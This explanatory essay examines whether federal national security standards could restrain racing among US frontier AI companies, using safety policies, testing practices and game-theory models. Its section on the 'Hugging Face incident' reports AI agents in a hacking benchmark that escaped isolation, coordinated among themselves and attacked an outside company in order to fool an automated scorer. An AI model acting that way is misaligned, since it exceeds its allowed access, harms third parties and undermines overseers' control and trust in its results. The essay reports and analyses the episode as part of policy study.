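# National security standards for AI as a restraint on racing among American companies

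## What are national security standards for AI, and what race would they restrain?

National security standards for AI are federal requirements on AI developers that the government justifies by citing threats to the country's security, such as a foreign state stealing a model or someone using one in an attack. Interest in them grew in 2026, when leaders and employees of the companies building the most capable AI said publicly that development might have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down first. One proposed solution is a federal rule that holds all of these companies to the same limits.

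### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind laboratory; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The group is small because entry is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten American firms at the frontier and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The small number is convenient for a regulator because a rule would apply to few companies.

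These companies compete for customers, investors' money and people who can train such models. The contest for money is the easiest to see. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI was reportedly considering the same, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

They also want to be first to automate AI research, which means using AI models to build better AI models (also called recursive self-improvement). A lead could compound, because the company with the best automated researchers would get the next model sooner, and that model would do better research still. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight,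 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure helps explain why no company wants to be second, but it does not show that AI research is already fully automated, since writing code is only part of research.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) described two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and considered neither meaningfully regulated. Federal rules can directly bind American companies but not Chinese ones, which is why China comes up whenever someone proposes such rules.

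These standards address corporate racing, meaning competition in which each company develops AI faster, or takes less care, than it would if its rivals had to keep to the same pace. For example, a company is racing if it cuts a month of safety tests because a rival is about to release a model. Ordinary competition, such as working hard to please customers, is not racing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

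### What makes something a standard

Washington and the companies already have several kinds of arrangement that people loosely call "standards", most of which are not binding. In a voluntary commitment, a company promises to do something but faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Twenty leading AI companies signed one at Seoul in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A technical norm is an agreed way of doing or measuring something, such as testing a model's skill at hacking, and has no force until a law or contract refers to it. A ban forbids an activity outright.

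A binding standard falls between a promise and a ban because it allows the activity to continue, but only under conditions that the government can enforce. A standard can still work as a ban for a time. If a company must pass a certain test before it may train a more capable model, and no company can yet pass, then training more capable models is banned until one can.

A common rule is a limit that binds every competing company at once, and some binding requirements don't do that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds but did not restrict its rivals' models. An order like that can slow one company while the others continue, so it may do little to restrain the race as a whole.

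### Which threats count

Theft is the most familiar threat. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organization. No company at that time met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, and stopping a major state's intelligence service requires stronger security than that level provides.

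AI models could also help people carry out attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later argued that the discovery had made AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

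Loss of control fits the traditional idea of national security less well, because the danger comes from a model acting against its own developer's intentions rather than from an enemy. Still, CSIS found that most of the American state bills it compared cover loss of control, and that all of them cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bills also set a high bar for harm, in the range of 50 to 100 deaths or more and over $1 billion in damage. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

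How much national security standards would restrain the race depends largely on whether they keep loss of control among the risks they cover. A standard that covers only theft and weapons would give the government reason to demand guards and tests, but it would do little about automated AI research, the part of the race that worries many insiders most. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants mandatory outside testing for loss of control, automated research, and cyber and biological risks.

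### Why national security and not consumer protection

One reason to set these standards nationally is that a tester judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon has to know which facts are dangerous, and some of those facts are secret. On these grounds, Lehane (2026), in *AI raises the stakes for national security*, proposed that the federal government set one standard for the most powerful systems, while the states keep responsibility for consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. Lehane argued that states acting alone can often only hold companies liable after the harm, whereas preventing it takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has.

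Lehane is OpenAI's chief of global affairs, and a single federal rulebook would spare OpenAI a lot of trouble with state laws. His argument also understates what states have done. California already requires developers to publish how they will prevent catastrophes, a similar New York law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois has approved a bill requiring outside evaluation. But Lehane seems right that no state can give its inspectors access to federal secrets.

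Treating AI as a national security matter also lets the government use powers it already has. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can tell a company that it needs a license, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

The last reason is political. The Biden administration created a federal institute to test advanced AI, and the Trump administration renamed it and kept it. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took this as a sign of bipartisan support. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Presenting a rule as a national security measure can help it get a hearing from both parties, but does not settle what it should require.

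### The federal bodies involved

The renamed institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the name changed again because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The older abbreviation is still more familiar.

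CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The same page also tells CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so CAISI both tests the industry and defends its interests.

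CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, MeriTalk reported. The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release. CAISI can test what a company chooses to hand over, but nothing in its list of duties allows it to compel a company to hand anything over. Its independence is also in some doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

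The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and works on cyber operations and defense. Under an executive order of June 2026, it runs classified tests of how well AI models can hack and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the makers of those models for early access. Companies may refuse, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight altogether, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

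Export controls belong to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. It licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and it can write privately to a single company, telling it that a particular transaction needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent these "is-informed" letters about chips bound for China. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic took the same form, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, called the extension to AI models unprecedented.

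So the power to compel companies and the relevant knowledge are largely in different offices. The export control office can compel a company, but its letters govern who may access a model, not how fast the company trains the next one. The NSA has the classified information, and CAISI has working relationships with most of the developers. The Brennan Center pointed out that the June order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the classified tests. None of these offices is responsible for setting the industry's pace.

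### From licensing to "Pacing the Frontier"

Proposals for binding federal rules predate the alarm of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI publicly called for the licensing of powerful models. President Biden's executive order that year did not require licenses. According to Belfield, the rules that followed required companies to notify the government before very large training runs, report on their security and their largest data centers, and share the results of safety tests. Belfield thought the notification requirement might eventually become a requirement for prior approval, like the one for rocket launches.

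Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 promising to remove obstacles to AI, and in May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden-era export rule on AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, opened with an attack on "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Yet the Action Plan also said the government should lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. The word "safety" was becoming less popular in Washington, but "security" appears 55 times in the plan, by CSIS's count.

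That left an opening when Mythos arrived in April 2026. The White House briefly considered requiring review before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme in June. OpenAI and Anthropic were also changing their positions, and that month they published plans for federal oversight eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan was far more precise about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, than about how to measure danger. Anthropic, which until then had mostly asked for transparency, now wanted mandatory tests and called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

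On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

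Support for the open letter varied by company. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough tally from the first evening, when 546 Anthropic employees had signed, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Signers made up about 4% of the three workforces combined, with senior researchers heavily represented. xAI was conspicuously missing, which matters more than the percentages because a slowdown that leaves out one serious competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.

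The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development across the frontier, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

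They also do not ask for national security standards. The term does not appear in the statement, and the effort they want is international. In their personal comments, they disagree about where to begin. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it would be enough to start with the United States and China. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start domestically, with stronger transparency about training and internal use of models. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

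The case for national security standards applies the signatories' premise to American companies. If each company would accept a slower or more careful pace as long as its rivals had to accept it too, one federal rule could hold them all to that pace, which no company can do alone.

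## Does competition make American AI companies less careful?

The case for a common rule depends on whether competition makes these companies less careful. Several company leaders say it does, and two companies have written terms about rivals into their safety policies. It is much harder to show that competition caused any particular lapse, including the best-known one, in which OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026. There is also some evidence that companies compete to be safer.

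### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Many frontier AI companies publish policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before building or releasing such a model. These commitments are largely voluntary, and each company can change its own policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has adequate safeguards. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what they should be. But under the heading "Marginal risk", the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must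 first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI says the last condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It would probably keep two companies that both followed it from repeatedly lowering their safety standards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other's. But one careless company could still lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk might not stop this, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little to the total risk.

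Anthropic has changed its position more. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A footnote from October 2024, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, covered the case of a rival crossing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. An Anthropic employee, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

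In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

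Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have good protections, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, and there Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

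Anthropic withdrew a safety promise and cited its competitors as a reason, which is the best documentary evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments. This evidence does not show that Anthropic has released a less safe model as a result. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It also rewrote its commitments because it had found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

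In August 2026, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not alone show that OpenAI was backing away from its limit, because the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

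### Shorter tests

The most specific evidence of haste is about testing before release. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models said the company had given them six months with GPT-4 but was allowing less than a week for o3, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough, and one who was testing o3 called the change "reckless". TechBriefly attributed the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek.

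OpenAI explained in its framework that month that new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. A few days of testing may be enough if a model is a small step beyond the last one and the testers already know what to look for. But the GPT-4 testers found some worrying abilities only after two months, so a test lasting under a week would have missed them.

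Later that year, Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks, and Altman declared a "code red" and told employees in a memo to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. The commentary in Built In cites internal memos as evidence that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known risks. The episode suggests that a rival's release can change OpenAI's priorities very quickly. But a company can rush out a product without skipping safety tests, and both cases concern only one company.

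### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. The models ran as agents, working through many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

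METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to examine what the agents had written. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have raised the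 agents' scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company found no effect on its own customers' data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

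OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not realize it until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

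Neither investigation named haste as a cause, but neither was well placed to find it. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at what the agents did between July 7 and 13, and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI blamed the models' misaligned behavior, its failure to apply its usual safeguards to all internal tests, and weak procedures for passing warnings upward, but it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents when it published its report. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

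The strongest evidence that haste contributed emerged a month later. On September 29, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response, according to the article's opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees were right to focus on monitoring, since OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

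That does not prove that racing caused the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a release date cannot fully explain why no one was monitoring it. (A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale.) A company may also set a deadline to please customers or investors, even when no rival is close behind.

### Competing to be safer

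Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can also start a "race to the top". A company that adopts a responsible practice shows that it is workable, and its rivals then have to match it or lose people and customers. Amodei (2026) gave an example from hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

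Companies copy one another's safety policies. GovAI counted 11 that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which was the first. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. But exceptions may spread the same way. Anthropic's footnote about less careful rivals appeared six months before OpenAI's exception.

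A race to the top probably works best for safeguards that are cheap or impress recruits, and less well for those that take time. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so. It gave up its commitment to pause, which could have delayed it by months.

Some companies have nevertheless accepted delays. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos's hacking abilities while the model was still unreleased. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, increases the computing they need by about 20%. That is a considerable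 burden for a company short of time, though OpenAI accepted it only after a public failure. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

A company might leave a test unmonitored to save time against competitors, because its models became dangerous sooner than it expected, or because it does not yet know what to watch for. All three explanations fit the Hugging Face incident. The Times reported that executives were in a hurry. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported Altman as saying that OpenAI's models had advanced faster than the company expected. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described researchers who thought that better security controls alone would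 not prevent similar incidents as agents improved, which suggests that more time would not have been enough without better methods.

Comparing companies does not show whether competition makes them less careful either. eWeek reported that a wider review found similar episodes involving models from Anthropic and Meta. The same competitive pressure may have made all three companies careless, or perhaps nobody in the industry yet knows how to contain such agents.

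Changes that look like corner-cutting can have innocent explanations. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between its full risk assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequency ahead of quality. OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which could mean it cared less about them. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also presented the case for moving risk analysts closer to the engineers who build the models.

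Answering this question would require comparing today's industry with the same industry without a race, and no one can observe the latter. Formal models of racing can show what rivals would do under certain assumptions, but not how much care OpenAI would have taken last summer if it had had no competitors. The closest evidence is internal records of why a company turned down a precaution, and the public usually sees those only when an unhappy employee shares them.

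### Testing, security and pace

The case that competition has made testing less careful is fairly strong for OpenAI and weak for the other companies. Testers gave specific durations, and the executives' reported reply to the two employees put the release schedule ahead of a safety concern. But there is no proof that the schedule would have been looser without rivals.

The economic argument that competition makes companies less careful about security is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In 2025 the Institute for Progress told the White House that American developers were "locked in a race" and would risk falling behind if they spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself fit that argument. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that every company reach roughly the fourth of RAND's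 five security levels, but its own plan commits it only to ambitious research projects on how to achieve such protection. However, that level is very difficult to reach, so even a company without rivals might not have reached it yet. And when Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, it said that the threats in question did not justify the extra protection, and did not mention competitors.

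The case that competition makes companies less careful is strongest for the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Such statements are convenient for people who would rather not slow down, but Anthropic also acted on this view when it dropped its promise to pause. A race to the top may even increase the pace. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he attributes the acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to automated AI research, which could speed up even a company with no rivals.

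## Why might a rule for every company slow a race that none can slow alone?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination should be so hard if each company would like to slow down. They are among several economists who have built mathematical models of the AI race.

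The basic problem can arise between just two companies, each deciding whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each pair lists company A's payoff first, then company B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both companies removes the two outcomes in which one races and the other does not, so they get either 3 each or 2 each.

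In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) showed how two countries could get stuck in the same way, with neither able to gain by changing course alone. American companies have a way out that countries lack, because their government can impose a rule on all of them.

The prisoner's dilemma arises only if a company does better by racing alone than when both companies are careful. Suppose racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that racing against a careful rival is worth 2.5 instead of 4. A would then rather be careful if B is careful, but would still race if B raced. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Companies in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that the others are complying. In a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty, because each would be tempted to cheat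 even if it trusted the rest.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building the AI, the probability must be above W/(W + D). For someone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 10%, and the essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both given estimates at least that high.

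But a company can't lose more than it owns. If it hopes to win a prize larger than its present value, the switch comes only above 50%. So an executive who fears for humanity and a shareholder in the same company may face different games.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the first formal model of the AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks. The model also includes "enmity", e, which ranges from 0, if a team does not care who wins, to 1, if it considers a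 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing to build an AI, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let s be the chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster, e how much a team minds losing to a rival, and μ how much capability matters, relative to cutting safety, in deciding who wins. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. No team wants a disaster, but each takes only as much care as makes sense given what the others are doing.

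This model has no calendar, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone had to take longer.

### What a month of delay costs one company

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled speed directly over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a share of its computing to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period. Safety research gets 5% of the computing, and customers get the rest.

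In the model, danger comes from using a powerful AI, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A slower company reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months at that level. Gan defines the value of a month, or V, as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. A total of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 means 75%.

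A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps its ordinary value and one also wins a prize, which is commercial leadership. The companies that finish earlier have better odds of winning it. Four quantities then determine how valuable a month must be before a company will accept the delay:

- N is the number of companies, which is 3.
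- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
- k is the strength of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^k, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- p is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which is 0.5.

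If one of three evenly matched companies delays by a month while the others do not, the wait itself lowers its expected payoff by r, or 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by k(N − 1)/N², or about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth 1.5 times (Np) the company's expected payoff, the worse odds lower that payoff by another 2.5%. In total, the delay lowers it by r + k(N − 1)p/N, or 2.75%.

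In return, the total danger falls by only V/N. The other two companies' models are as dangerous as before, so one company's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. It protects the rivals too, but the company does not count their gain. It accepts the month only if V/N is at least as large as the cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

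Under a common rule, all three delay together, so the danger falls by the full V. None of them loses ground, and one of them still wins the prize in the end. The only remaining cost is the wait:

V ≥ r = 0.25% a month

A company acting alone will accept a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger. Of the 8.25%, impatience accounts for 0.25 points, ignoring the danger to rivals for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5.

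### What a common rule achieves in the model

In Gan's baseline, a month of delay at racing speed is worth about 8.3%, just enough to justify the delay for a company acting alone. Each further month removes less danger as the companies slow down, so racing companies do not slow down, while companies under a common rule keep slowing until another month is worth only 0.25%.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
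|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay capped at 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest, but each company chooses alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no cap | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The uncapped rule nearly halts research. Research still finishes within six years because computing in the model doubles every six months, whatever the companies do. By month 69, computing would be roughly 2,900 times its starting level, and 0.06% of that is more than the companies' entire original stock. Investors would probably not keep paying for so much computing with research nearly stopped, even if customers used the rest. The capped rule is easier to imagine, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points with one year of delay.

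Gan's common rule maximizes the companies' combined payoff. It leaves out what customers would lose by getting better AI later and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A government that counted those losses might choose a faster or slower pace.

If only one company slows to 0.06%, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of what a common rule at the same level would achieve. Most of the improvement comes from the first company's own models becoming safer. If its rivals had not reacted at all, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%. Milder restraint follows the same pattern:

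| Research share of the one restrained company | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Rivals do not speed up in any of these cases. A company whose rival has nearly dropped out already has much better odds of winning, so it has less to gain from hurrying. If the prize were smaller, though, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

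Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by one company. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. This qualifies the claim that no company can slow the race alone. The hard part is making the commitment convincing, given that Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years.

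Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also helps only partly. In Gan's model, when every company's safety share rose from 5% to 25%, the companies increased their capability research from 50% of computing to 75%. They sped up because more safety research leaves less danger for a delay to remove. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed, to slow the race.

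A fall of 21 points is still substantial. The model may also exaggerate how much companies would speed up. They spend 75% of their computing on capability research and 25% on safety, which leaves none for customers, and they can do this only because the model leaves out customer revenue. Gan found a milder effect when safety research was made a quarter more productive. The chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the companies had kept the same speed, but they sped up and it fell only to 66%.

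### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments about a scenario rather than findings. Gan then chose the strength of the contest, k, so that racing companies would put half their computing into research. The model therefore cannot predict how fast companies will race, but it can show how strong the contest must be to explain a race at the assumed speed, and how much slower the same companies would go under a common rule.

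The model's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. Gan set how fast safety knowledge accumulates to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a strict safety regime would cut the 75% to about 40%. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, each extra month would only add exposure to dangerous models, and companies would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. Anyone who thinks researchers need more capable models before they can learn much about controlling them has good reason to doubt the benefits of an early slowdown. The model also excludes any danger after the takeoff period ends.

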